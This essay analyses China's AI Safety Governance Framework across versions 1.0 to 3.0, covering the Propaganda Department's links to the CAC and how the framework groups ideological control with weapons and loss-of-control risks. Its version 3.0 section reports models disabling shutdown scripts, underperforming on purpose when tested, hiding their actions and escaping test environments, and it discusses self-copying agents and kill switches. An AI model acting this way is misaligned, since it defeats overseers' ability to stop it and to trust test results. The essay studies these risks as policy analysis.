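# Propaganda and Ideological-Security Concerns in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

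## Who issues the framework and how the Propaganda Department is connected to it

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese policy document that classifies the risks of artificial intelligence, then recommends technical countermeasures, then wider governance measures. It is published by the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a national standards committee. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. All three versions follow that order and have official English translations.

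The framework's list of risks is disputed because it includes dangers to ideology, online content and public thinking alongside help with building weapons and loss of human control over AI, both familiar worries among AI safety researchers in the West. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis of version 2.0, counted nearly thirty risks and called the Party's ranking of them a key open question. The list could be a censorship programme presented in the vocabulary of AI safety, or a real attempt at AI safety by people who control information as an ordinary part of their job. Which reading is more plausible depends partly on who issued the document and how close they are to the Central Propaganda Department, the Communist Party body in charge of ideology, media and public messaging.

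### The bodies behind the document

China's Standardization Administration formed TC260, according to *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), a report on version 1.0 of the framework by the state news agency Xinhua. The committee writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. It works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI.

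According to Xinhua's release notice for version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 organised the drafting under CAC guidance. It lists the drafters as a state institute for cyberspace research, the CAC's own data and technology support centre, other research institutes and companies. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, again under the CAC. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements in that version include Alibaba and Huawei alongside universities and research labs.

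It is unclear from the notices alone whether CAC "guidance" meant choosing the risks, editing drafts or just approving the result. But the agency's role appears to be more than nominal. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC, having issued rules on generative AI, has held back from new binding law and maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates. By that account, the framework is as much the CAC's policy instrument as TC260's.

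The CAC is also an unusual regulator because it is a Party body. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the most detailed study of its legal position among those cited here, quotes a 2018 government notice that describes "a single institution with two nameplates". The institution writes rules, issues licences and fines companies as the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The same notice places the whole institution under the Party's Central Committee, outside the ordinary structure of government. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022, it withheld the full decision in the underlying security review on national security grounds.

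### What the Propaganda Department does

The Department's official English name is the Publicity Department. The Chinese term, *xuanchuan*, covers both publicity and propaganda and carries less of a stigma than the English "propaganda". Li Shulei, a member of the Party's Politburo, heads the Department. In November 2026 he gave a talk there on the decisions of a recent Party plenum. Xinhua's *学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神中央宣讲团在中宣部宣讲* (2026) reports that he told the whole "propaganda and culture system" to study the decisions and build an atmosphere for spreading them. This is typical of the Department's work, which includes passing the Party's line to the organisations that produce news, culture and theory. Its reach extends to publishing. *Speaker Bio*, an official biography on the MWC Barcelona conference site, lists its subject as a past vice-minister of the Department and head of the national press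 and copyright administrations.

The Department now also regards AI as part of its business wherever AI affects public opinion. Four days before that talk, Li gave the keynote speech at the World Media Summit in Beijing. The summit's theme was the mission of the media during "intelligent transformation", and participants discussed how news organisations might help improve AI governance, according to Xinhua's *第七届世界媒体峰会在北京举办 李书磊出席开幕式并发表主旨演讲* (2026). None of this shows that the Department helped TC260 draft the framework.

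### The documented ties

The clearest tie is Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department who also runs the CAC, the agency that guided every version of the framework. His byline on *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang, 2026), published in the Party journal *Qiushi* in December 2026, lists him as deputy head of the Department, director of the Party commission's office, and director of the CAC, in that order. Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018) reported that he already held both the Department post and the commission office post when he took over in 2018, and DigiChina found the same three titles in the same order in 2022.

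The CAC itself grew out of the propaganda system. Its predecessor began in May 2011 as a sub-office of the State Council Information Office, the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. Its mission was to clean up the internet, manage online content and news, and coordinate the government's own online propaganda. The predecessor's first director was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, and CCP Watch (2018) traces a similar background for Lu Wei, who led the CAC after its 2014 reorganisation. According to MERICS (2020), a German institute that studies China, the agency focused in those early years on controlling information rather than on defending against hackers.

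The CAC's remit has since grown considerably. DigiChina traces the expansion through the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the data security and privacy laws of 2021, which gave the CAC powers over network equipment, data exports and personal information. These duties give the CAC reasons to care about hacked models and leaked training data, independent of the Propaganda Department's views. Its origins therefore explain its concern with content risk, but not the other risks the framework lists.

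The CAC sits under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Rogier Creemers, a Leiden University scholar of Chinese digital policy, told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the CAC houses the commission's secretariat and that the commission brings together the heads of all important Party and state bodies. The commission began in 2014 as a "leading group", with Liu Yunshan, a veteran of the propaganda system, as one of its two vice chairs. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the early membership as a mix of economic and technology policymakers and departments responsible for ideological and international security. That mix closely resembles the mix of risks in the framework, but the resemblance is only suggestive because almost nothing is public about how the commission works. As of 2022, DigiChina could find no report of the group meeting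 since it became a full commission in 2018.

TC260 released all three versions of the framework during China Cybersecurity Week, a yearly campaign to teach the public about online safety. Xinhua's *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕* (2026) lists the Central Propaganda Department first among the ten joint hosts of the 2026 opening ceremony, where version 3.0 appeared. The department also comes first in Xinhua's English report on the 2024 event, *China launches Cybersecurity Week with focus on people* (2024).

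The Department's role as a host is weak evidence that it helped write the framework. The other hosts in 2026 include the central bank, the national trade union federation and the women's federation, which presumably had no part in classifying AI risks. China Daily's *每日一词∣2022年国家网络安全宣传周 2022 China Cybersecurity Week* (2022) lists the same ten hosts two years before the framework was first released. The Department was not a host in 2015, judging by a handbook for that year's event, the Office of the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs' *网络安全知识笔记* (2015). The week is a mass publicity campaign, with the word *xuanchuan* ("publicity" or "propaganda") in its Chinese name, so a publicity department is an obvious sponsor, and its first place in the list probably reflects rank. TC260 had its own reason to be in the host city in 2026, since it was holding a "standards week" there, as Jin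 (2026) reported for the *People's Daily* in *2026年国家网络安全宣传周将于9月14日至20日开展*.

### What nobody has documented

No source discussed here shows the Central Propaganda Department drafting, reviewing or approving any version of the framework. Xinhua's reports on versions 1.0 and 3.0 don't mention the department, and neither does the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated in full. When discussing who was behind version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer describe the CAC, two bodies under it and a coalition of experts.

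The lack of a public record of the Propaganda Department's involvement is weaker evidence that it wasn't involved than it would be with an ordinary ministry, because the CAC doesn't publish its internal structure, its budget, or the standard document in which a Chinese agency sets out its duties and staffing. The two bodies could easily consult informally without leaving a public trace. Zhuang, who holds a senior post in both, could bring the Department's concerns to the CAC without a meeting.

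The CAC and the Central Propaganda Department share a leader, but they are separate organisations. The Lowy Institute describes how the young CAC struggled to rein in better-resourced agencies, including the Department, which suggests that the CAC was not simply a branch of it. The safest reading is that the Department has a direct and well-documented channel for raising its concerns with the agency that guides the framework. It is not known whether anyone used that channel to influence a particular line of the text.

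### Anquan and ideological security

Part of the puzzle comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" from accidents and "security" against enemies. TC260 calls its document a "safety" framework in English, while Xinhua's English report on version 1.0 called it a "security governance framework" and then, a few lines later, wrote of being prudent "to ensure safety". The committee's own name also contains *anquan*, translated there as the "security" in "cybersecurity". An English reader who sees "AI safety" on the cover expects a document about accidents and misbehaving models, which is a narrower scope than *anquan* would suggest to a Chinese official.

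National security in China includes ideological security, meaning the protection of the Party's official ideology from challenge. Zhuang explains why in his 2026 *Qiushi* article, quoting Xi's warning that the Party cannot pass the test of long-term governance if it cannot pass the test of the internet. Zhuang writes that a foul online environment damages mainstream values and dissolves consensus, which harms the country's development and security. He had already set out a programme for Party control of online information in a 2018 essay in the same journal, translated in DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018). In the 2026 article he extends the discussion to AI, writing that regulators used to govern mainly information but must now also govern data, algorithms, large models and AI agents.

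He then names the risks of new technology in a single phrase: inaccurate information, ethical lapses and technology out of control. In Chinese, each is a four-character term built on the same character for "losing". His examples also group these risks together. Large models bring deepfakes, false information and "data poisoning", the deliberate corruption of training data. Agents are moving towards making their own decisions, and criminals may exploit them. Recommendation algorithms bring addiction, bias and information bubbles. He prescribes one system of registration, assessment, monitoring and response for all of these risks.

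This largely explains how one document can treat censorship and technical failure as the same kind of problem. To the regulator, a chatbot that criticises the Party and one that leaks private data have both produced something the state did not permit, and the same office has to make the company fix it. Sheehan and Singer describe this logic as a fear that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control.

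An engineer would object that the two cases are very different, because a model that accurately answers a question about a banned subject has not malfunctioned, and filtering out the answer does not make the model more reliable. Zhuang's "technology out of control" is also a looser idea than loss of control in the AI safety sense, where people cannot stop or reverse what a system does. His example for agents is criminals exploiting them. His article is about the online environment in general and never mentions the framework, so it is evidence of how the head of the CAC thinks, but not of what TC260's drafters had in mind.

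### Existing law and the framework's status

Chinese companies were legally required to control their models' output before version 1.0 existed. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, ban content that incites subversion of the state and require public-facing services to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic and political virtues. Zhuang calls the Measures the world's first legislation dedicated to generative AI and reports that more than 1,300 services have since registered with the authorities.

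None of the framework's three versions is legally binding, so a company that ignored them all would not break the law by doing so. Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, and Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would, because the committee that publishes the framework also writes the standards. Items in the framework can therefore become obligations later, but rules on political content were binding from the start, independently of the framework.

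## Version 1.0 (2024): ideology, cognitive warfare and loss of control in one list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, 13 inherent and 13 from application. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model whose reasoning nobody can trace, or training data that an attacker has corrupted. Application risks come from how people use AI and from the effects of its spread on society. The framework sorts application risks into four groups by where the harm would fall: cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking ("cognitive risks") and ethics.

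A table at the back matches every risk with one or more technical measures. It is the best guide to what the committee wanted done about each risk, though some matches are odd.

| Entry | Risk | Technical measures in the closing table |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1(a) | Poor explainability | 4.1.1(a): explain how the system reaches its outputs |
| 3.1.1(b) | Bias and discrimination | 4.1.1(b): secure development standards |
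| 3.1.1(c) | Weak robustness | 4.1.1(b) |
| 3.1.1(d) | Stealing and tampering | 4.1.1(b) |
| 3.1.1(e) | Unreliable output | 4.1.1(a), (b) |
| 3.1.1(f) | Adversarial attack | 4.1.1(b) |
| 3.1.2(a) | Illegal collection and use of data | 4.1.2(a): follow data and privacy rules |
| 3.1.2(b) | Improper content and poisoning in training data | 4.1.2(b): protect intellectual property; (c): exclude weapons data; (d): secure sensitive data; (e): use truthful, diverse data; (f): obey cross-border and export rules |
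| 3.1.2(c) | Unregulated data annotation | 4.1.2(e) |
| 3.1.2(d) | Data leakage | 4.1.2(c), (d) |
| 3.1.3(a) | Defects and backdoors | 4.1.3(a): disclose capabilities and label outputs; (b): protect platforms that host several models |
| 3.1.3(b) | Computing infrastructure | 4.1.3(c): run computing platforms safely |
| 3.1.3(c) | Supply chain | 4.1.3(d): check chips, software and data sources |
| 3.2.1(a) | Information and content safety | 4.2.1(a): prevent tampering with the running model |
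| 3.2.1(b) | Confusing facts, misleading users, bypassing authentication | 4.2.1(a) |
| 3.2.1(c) | Leaks through improper use | 4.2.1(b): safeguard sensitive data in outputs |
| 3.2.1(d) | Abuse for cyberattacks | 4.2.1(a) |
| 3.2.1(e) | Security flaws spread by model reuse | 4.2.1(a), (b) |
| 3.2.2(a) | Traditional economic and social security | 4.2.2(b): trace end use to prevent weapons-making |
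| 3.2.2(b) | Illegal and criminal activities | 4.2.2(a): limit services and cut features open to abuse; (b) |
| 3.2.2(c) | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | 4.2.2(a), (b) |
| 3.2.3(a) | "Information cocoons" | 4.2.3(b): prevent abusive profiling of users |
| 3.2.3(b) | Cognitive warfare | 4.2.3(a): identify and regulate untrue or unexpected outputs; (b); (c): develop tests for AI-generated content |
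| 3.2.4(a) | Social discrimination and the "intelligence divide" | 4.2.4(a): filter data and check outputs for discrimination |
| 3.2.4(b) | Challenges to the traditional social order | 4.2.4(a); (b): emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
| 3.2.4(c) | AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | 4.2.4(b) |

The original also has a column for wider governance measures, which lists the same five for all thirteen application risks: grading AI systems by risk, making AI services traceable, training specialists, public education with industry self-regulation, and international cooperation.

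Nearly all of the inherent risks are ordinary engineering problems, familiar to security teams at large software companies. Two entries are also political. In the supply chain entry, the drafters blame "certain countries" for export restrictions that cut off chips and software. The training data entry is partly about content control, since the drafters worry that bad data will lead models to produce "illegal, malicious, or extreme information."

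### Ideology, cocoons and the social order

The phrase "ideological security" appears once in the English text, in entry 3.2.1(a) on information and content safety. TC260 warns that AI-generated content can spread false information, bias, private data and material that infringes rights, threatening citizens' lives and property, national security and ideological security. It adds that a model without strong safeguards may answer a harmful prompt with illegal information.

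Content risk is the risk that an AI system produces or spreads false, illegal or politically forbidden information. An invented court case, a leaked phone number and a banned opinion all seem to belong under the same entry.

Section 3.2.3 covers cognitive risk, meaning AI's influence on what people believe and value. The first of its two entries is about information cocoons, which form when a service learns what a person likes and then shows them little else. The framework predicts that AI will make this profiling more thorough, covering a user's needs, intentions and habits and even "mainstream public awareness over a certain period".

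People outside China worry about a similar effect, usually called a "filter bubble". Some Chinese scholars also worry about its political consequences. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, argue in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* that AI may distance some users from mainstream ideology and weaken their identification with the political system. One remedy they propose is stronger human gatekeeping over recommendation algorithms. The cocoon entry in version 1.0 doesn't raise this political concern or mention ideology.

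The other entry, 3.2.3(b), is about cognitive warfare. It describes AI being used to make fake news, images and video, to promote terrorism and extremism, and to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also mentions social media bots gaining "discourse power and agenda-setting power", meaning influence over what people talk about and on whose terms.

Chinese researchers had published figures that supported the concern about bots. *社交机器人参与社交网络舆论建构的策略分析* (Zhang Hongzhong and Wang Jingyi, 2023) reports that bots sent nearly 19% of the tweets about the 2016 US election, and that 22.5% of the accounts discussing China-related aspects of the Ukraine conflict on Twitter within a week of its outbreak were bots. Such figures depend heavily on how researchers decide which accounts are bots.

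The social order entry, 3.2.4(b), is the vaguest on the list. Sheehan and Singer call it a "brief and ambiguous" reference to labour, but the drafters also say that AI may transform traditional views on fertility and education. A change in views about having children is hard to classify as either a technical fault or a misuse of AI.

### Weapons and uncontrollable AI

Entry 3.2.2(c), listed among the real-world risks directly after ordinary crime, covers the misuse of "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. The Framework warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This list matches the CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) category common in Western safety policy, except that it has missiles in place of radiological weapons. The entry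 also covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically.

TC260 lists uncontrollable AI last, as risk 3.2.4(c), in the ethics category with discrimination and the social order. In a single sentence, it raises the possibility of AI acquiring outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. AI safety researchers elsewhere worry about the same scenario, except for self-awareness, which most arguments about the danger don't require.

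The phrase "loss of control" appears in a different entry, 3.2.2(a), which covers AI in sectors such as energy, transport and medicine. There it means that a system breaks down because of misuse or outside attack. Searching the document for the phrase would therefore lead a reader to the entry that covers self-driving cars, but not to the one about self-replicating AI.

The drafters may have put an AI that escapes everyone's control under ethics because it didn't obviously fit the other three groups, which covered cyberspace, physical and cognitive risks. Or they may have thought of the scenario as more a philosophical question than a practical one. The words "in the future" in the entry's title point slightly towards the second explanation, but the text isn't enough to confirm either.

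### Three cases, from risk to remedy

Suppose a public chatbot falsely tells a user that a provincial governor has resigned over a bribe. The obvious entry for this is 3.2.1(a), content safety. The table lists one measure for it, a mechanism to stop anyone interfering with the model while it runs. This might help if a hacker caused the false story, but it does nothing if the model made it up, which is at least as likely.

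Other entries in the document would help the company more. An invented story is also "unreliable output" under 3.1.1(e), which calls for better explainability and secure development standards. If the model learned the story from its training data, the entry on improper training data applies, and one of its five measures is to filter out wrong data. The Chinese trade publication 数字经济 (2026) points out that false AI-generated content may become training data for the next model, so each problem can make the other worse.

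Measure 4.2.3(a), under which providers should identify "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs" and regulate them according to law, fits the case best. The framework lists it under cognitive risks, and the table links it only to cognitive warfare. "Unexpected" is also much broader than "untruthful". An engineer would take it to mean output that departs from the specification, but it could also cover a true answer on a forbidden subject. Because "according to law" brings in the existing rules on political content, the measure easily allows for censorship even though it doesn't mention politics.

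If a foreign government ran thousands of AI-driven accounts to spread a fake video of a bank collapse to Chinese users, this would be cognitive warfare, and all three measures in 4.2.3 would apply. The output rule (a) could stop a Chinese model from producing the material, limits on profiling (b) could make it harder to choose targets, and better detection tools (c) could expose the video.

But a foreign government would probably use its own models, which Chinese law does not cover, so only detection would help much. None of the three measures deals with the bot accounts themselves. The profiling measure is aimed at "abuse" of systems that infer a user's mindset, which leaves room for uses the authorities consider legitimate.

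For the last case, suppose an AI agent copies itself onto a rented server and begins buying more computing power. The table matches this risk, 3.2.4(c), with a single measure, 4.2.4(b), under which AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". This might let an operator shut off an agent running part of a power grid, but it does not cover an agent on an ordinary commercial server. Even in a key sector, shutting off one copy does not help locate the others, and the measure does not call for developers to test whether a model can replicate.

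Other sections of the framework contain some relevant advice. They call for registration of systems above a certain computing and reasoning threshold (5.1), research on explainability (5.6), and emergency plans and drills for AI incidents (5.7). The framework advises developers to find reliable "alignment algorithms" to keep value and ethical risks controllable (6.1d). It advises users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and control (6.3h) and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident (6.3i). These precautions are sensible, but none specifically addresses an AI that is trying to escape.

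Concordia AI, a research organisation, reached a similar verdict in its newsletter AI Safety in China soon after the release. It wrote that the framework gives "substantial treatment" to frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most advanced models, but that the technical measures largely lack provisions aimed at them. This seems right about uncontrollable AI but too harsh about weapons. The framework says that weapons data should be kept out of training sets (4.1.2c) and that providers should trace end uses to prevent anyone from using their systems to build weapons of mass destruction (4.2.2b). Both measures are short on detail, but they target the risk.

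### Does the number of measures show priority?

Cognitive warfare has three measures and uncontrollable AI has one, but these counts don show how much the drafters cared about propaganda relative to losing control of AI. Seventeen of the 26 risks have just one measure, including content safety, the only entry that names ideological security. Improper and poisoned training data has the most measures, five, which range from copyright to export controls.

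The table also matches risks to remedies too carelessly to be relied on much. For a failing self-driving car or medical system (3.2.2a), it lists tracing end use to prevent weapons manufacture. The rule against weapons data in training sets appears in the row on data leakage but not in the row on weapons misuse. For unlabelled AI content, the table lists protection against tampering instead of the obvious remedy, the clear labelling in 4.1.3(a). Uncontrollable AI is one of several risks with a remedy that doesn't fit.

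The drafters did not rank the risks in any other way either. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), describes the first version as "a static list of risks". The framework had no grading system until version 2.0. The only priority the drafters stated openly was the "innovative development of AI".

A weaker point still holds, which is that Version 1.0 offers more concrete remedies for cognitive warfare than for uncontrollable AI. For cognitive warfare it proposes specific measures, such as testing for AI-generated content, but for uncontrollable AI it proposes only general emergency planning. This difference could reflect priorities, but it could equally reflect know-how, because by 2024 China had been regulating online content for years and nobody had a tested remedy for runaway AI.

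The European Union also groups manipulation with catastrophic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets TC260's risk classes beside the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. None of those four covers the protection of an official ideology.

The English text of version 1.0 never names the Communist Party or "core socialist values". Neither does the Chinese text in Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's repost with an abridged final section. This makes it less likely that the drafters simply removed the terms for foreign readers, although the introduction does present the document as a contribution to global AI governance. The omission is weak evidence of how much the drafters cared about political content,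 because binding rules already required companies to uphold those values.

The Chinese text is blunter than the English in places. In the Chinese, AI may "overturn" (颠覆) traditional views on work, births and education, and bots "seize" (抢占) discourse power, where the English has "transforming" and "gaining". The "personal mindset" that AI might infer from a user's questions is closer to "ideological leanings" (思想倾向) in the original. The Chinese is more tentative about uncontrollable AI. It does "not rule out" (不排除) such behaviour, while the English states that "there is a risk".

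## Versions 2.0 and 3.0: how loss of control gained ground

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. In the preface, Jiang reports, the drafters attributed the quick revision to breakthroughs "beyond expectation". They cited far more capable reasoning models and the open release of small, powerful models that made AI much easier to deploy. The drafters kept the overall structure of version 1.0 but added a third class of risk, a principle on preventing loss of control, a grading system and an appendix on trustworthy AI. Version 1.0 had covered AI escaping human control in one sentence at the bottom of its list. Version 2.0 gives the risk more prominence, partly through new material and partly by moving existing text.

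### The derivative class

Version 2.0 adds derivative risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society, the environment and human control, to the inherent and application risks of version 1.0. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives job replacement, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education and innovation as examples. Sheehan and Singer call the new discussion of work "a marked upgrade". The drafters now write that the value of labour and the demand for traditional labour are both falling. They also worry about users who become emotionally dependent on human-like chatbots.

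Much of the derivative-risk class comes from version 1.0. It includes everything in that version's ethics group: discrimination, the social order and uncontrollable AI. The passage on the social order is almost a copy. Jiang quotes it as saying that AI is "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education", which is the same as the 2024 sentence except for a stronger English verb.

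The passage on AI seeking power also repeats its predecessor's chain of events, from acquiring outside resources to competing with humans for control. It adds one idea, that this might follow from sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. In China Daily's English the scenario "cannot be excluded", which matches the cautious Chinese wording of 2024 better than that year's official translation did.

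Moving the passage was still an improvement. An AI that seeks power on its own is not really an "application" risk, since nobody has to misuse it, and it never fitted well when grouped with discrimination. But the move alone is weak evidence of how worried the drafters were.

### A principle and an off switch

The parts of version 2.0 that had no equivalent in 2024 are stronger evidence. The framework's governance principles now include one on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that this principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. An appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", starts with the same subject. Sheehan and Singer quote its demand for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep "the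 final decision-making authority".

Version 2.0 also has a more specific remedy than version 1.0, which asked for emergency controls in key sectors. The new version suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker here cuts a system off when something goes badly wrong, and one-click control lets an operator stop it with a single command.

A working switch would stop an agent that misbehaves on a company's own servers. Like the emergency controls in version 1.0, it is much less useful once the agent has copied itself elsewhere. It also fails if the agent can interfere with it, a problem that version 3.0 addresses a year later.

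### Weapons knowledge

Version 1.0 had already warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Version 2.0 explains that developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basic science behind such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up outside documents before answering. Extremists or terrorists could use either route to get knowledge they would otherwise lack. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

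One remedy, which version 1.0 also recommended, is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets. This addresses only half of the problem as the framework now describes it, because a model trained without such data can still retrieve a dangerous document.

The "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons in this entry's title means that governments lose control over who can build them. The scenario does not involve an AI escaping human control, so a reader who counted appearances of "loss of control" in version 2.0 would overestimate how much of the document concerns runaway AI.

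### Five levels, three factors

DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary of version 1.0, contrasted that version with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk with different rules for each. Version 1.0 only named categories of risk, while version 2.0 has five levels, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

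A system's risk level depends on what it is used for, how intelligent it is, and how widely it is used. A customer service chatbot with two hundred million users would rate high on the last factor and probably low on the other two. An agent that controls a dam's gates might have only one user and still warrant a high risk level.

The grading system doesn't show which risks matter most to the drafters. All three factors describe the AI system and its setting, not whether the harm would fall on the Party's ideology or on human life. Scale would raise the grade of a popular chatbot, which suits a regulator worried about public opinion, and intelligence would raise the grade of a capable agent, which suits one worried about losing control. Sheehan and Singer find the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and the drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten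 days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

### Wang and Hong on version 2.0

Two Chinese experts highlighted the new material on extreme risks. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" in governance logic, from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He wrote that the new section goes beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" to cover social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival. Hong counted the extreme risks among the most important updates. In the passage that Sheehan and Singer translated, he wrote that version 2.0 brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, giving weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples.

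Hong gives version 2.0 too much credit, since both of his examples were already in version 1.0. Version 2.0 made them more prominent and covered weapons in more detail.

Wang's commentary ran on the CAC's own website, and China Daily, a state newspaper, reported both men's views. These publications are better evidence of what officials were happy to have people read about version 2.0 than of what independent experts thought of it. Still, Wang's commentary shows that the CAC, which began as an agency for controlling online information, was willing to publish an argument that AI safety has to cover more than harmful content.

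Wang did not suggest dropping the older concerns, though. He treated content and cognitive confrontation as already familiar to everyone in the field. He also said version 2.0 aimed to protect national security, social stability and the survival of humanity. The first two are the usual grounds for controlling political speech in China.

Not everyone close to the state ranked loss of control so highly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report, published before version 3.0, in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but made it a medium-to-low governance priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon.

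### Version 3.0: from a distant scenario to a present fault

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, treats the risk as much closer. Its preface says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that it already shows signs of "self-acceleration", with models learning, optimising and recursively improving themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

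The most telling change is in the list of inherent risks. Entry 2.1.1(d), "behaviour departs from expectations", covers the risk that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get around safety protections. The model may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Version 1.0 had nothing like this among its inherent risks. The entry is in the same group as made-up answers, a common fault of language models.

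A box beneath the entry gives examples, which the drafters attribute to industry reports. Some models, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some noticed that they were being tested and performed worse on purpose, or covered up what they had done. Others broke out of their test environment to get a better score and intruded into real systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and to trust safety test results.

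The first example raises a problem for the remedy in version 2.0, because one-click control depends on the system stopping when someone presses the button, and the models in that example didn't stop. The other examples suggest that testing is a weaker safeguard than it appears. If a model can tell when somebody is testing it, a good result may show only that it behaved well during the test.

The examples don't require a model to be self-aware or to want power. In the drafters' account, the models were mostly trying to finish a task or raise a score. The entry is easier to defend than the sentence about AI competing with humanity for control, because engineers can look for the behaviour in current models. The introduction to the risk list still includes the more distant scenario of AI breaking free of human control as a derivative risk, so version 3.0 covers loss of control twice, as a fault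 in today's models and as a possible consequence for society.

The principle on preventing loss of control remains, numbered 1.5, and now lists agents that act out of control as a prominent risk. The framework also calls for work on shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks. The same paragraph describes promoting innovation as the first priority, so these provisions are not a call to slow down.

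### Agents

Agents get their own group of application risks (2.2.1) and a separate appendix, a risk management framework that takes up nine of the 48 pages of the document's Chinese text. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), sees the attention to agents and to embodied AI, such as robots, as a "structural shift", because an agent's online actions can now directly affect the physical world.

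Most of the entries in 2.2.1 describe ordinary security problems. For example, someone might steal the credentials of an agent that books business travel, feed the agent false data through a booking tool, or plant a false instruction in its memory that causes a bad decision weeks later. The agent might also misunderstand what its user wants. These problems are serious for a company, but most are the fault of a human attacker or a careless designer.

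Entry 2.2.3(c), on cyberattacks, comes closer to loss of control. An agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form its own intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack. The framework says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

CCTV's report on version 3.0 (2026) quoted officials from two of the bodies that Xinhua lists as drafters, and they talked mainly about testing. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, checks by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Regulators could use tests like these to find out whether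 a model resists shutdown or whether it will criticise the Party.

### Value alignment and illegal output

Version 3.0 connects the two purposes most closely in its entry on training data, 2.1.3(a). It states that false or biased training data affects a model's "value alignment", makes its output less accurate and trustworthy, and may even lead it to produce illegal information.

In AI safety research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue what people intend. Version 1.0 mentioned alignment algorithms in its advice to developers, and version 2.0 made value alignment part of its principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 also gives poor alignment as a reason a model might produce content that breaks the law.

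The drafters don't say in this entry whose values they mean. "Illegal information" covers fraud and instructions for crime, but in China it also covers political material banned under the 2023 rules on generative AI. A developer who wants to comply would probably train the model to refuse requests for bomb recipes and banned political essays in much the same way. The wording therefore leaves room for ideological control without mentioning ideology, as "according to law" did in version 1.0.

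"Value alignment" in the framework seems to mean more than censorship. Among the model risks, entry 2.1.1(b) describes models that fail to absorb safety rules because of insufficient "safety alignment" in training, a problem most safety researchers anywhere would recognise. The same entry criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms and users cannot adjust them, which suggests an interest in more than control.

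### What happened to ideology and cognitive warfare

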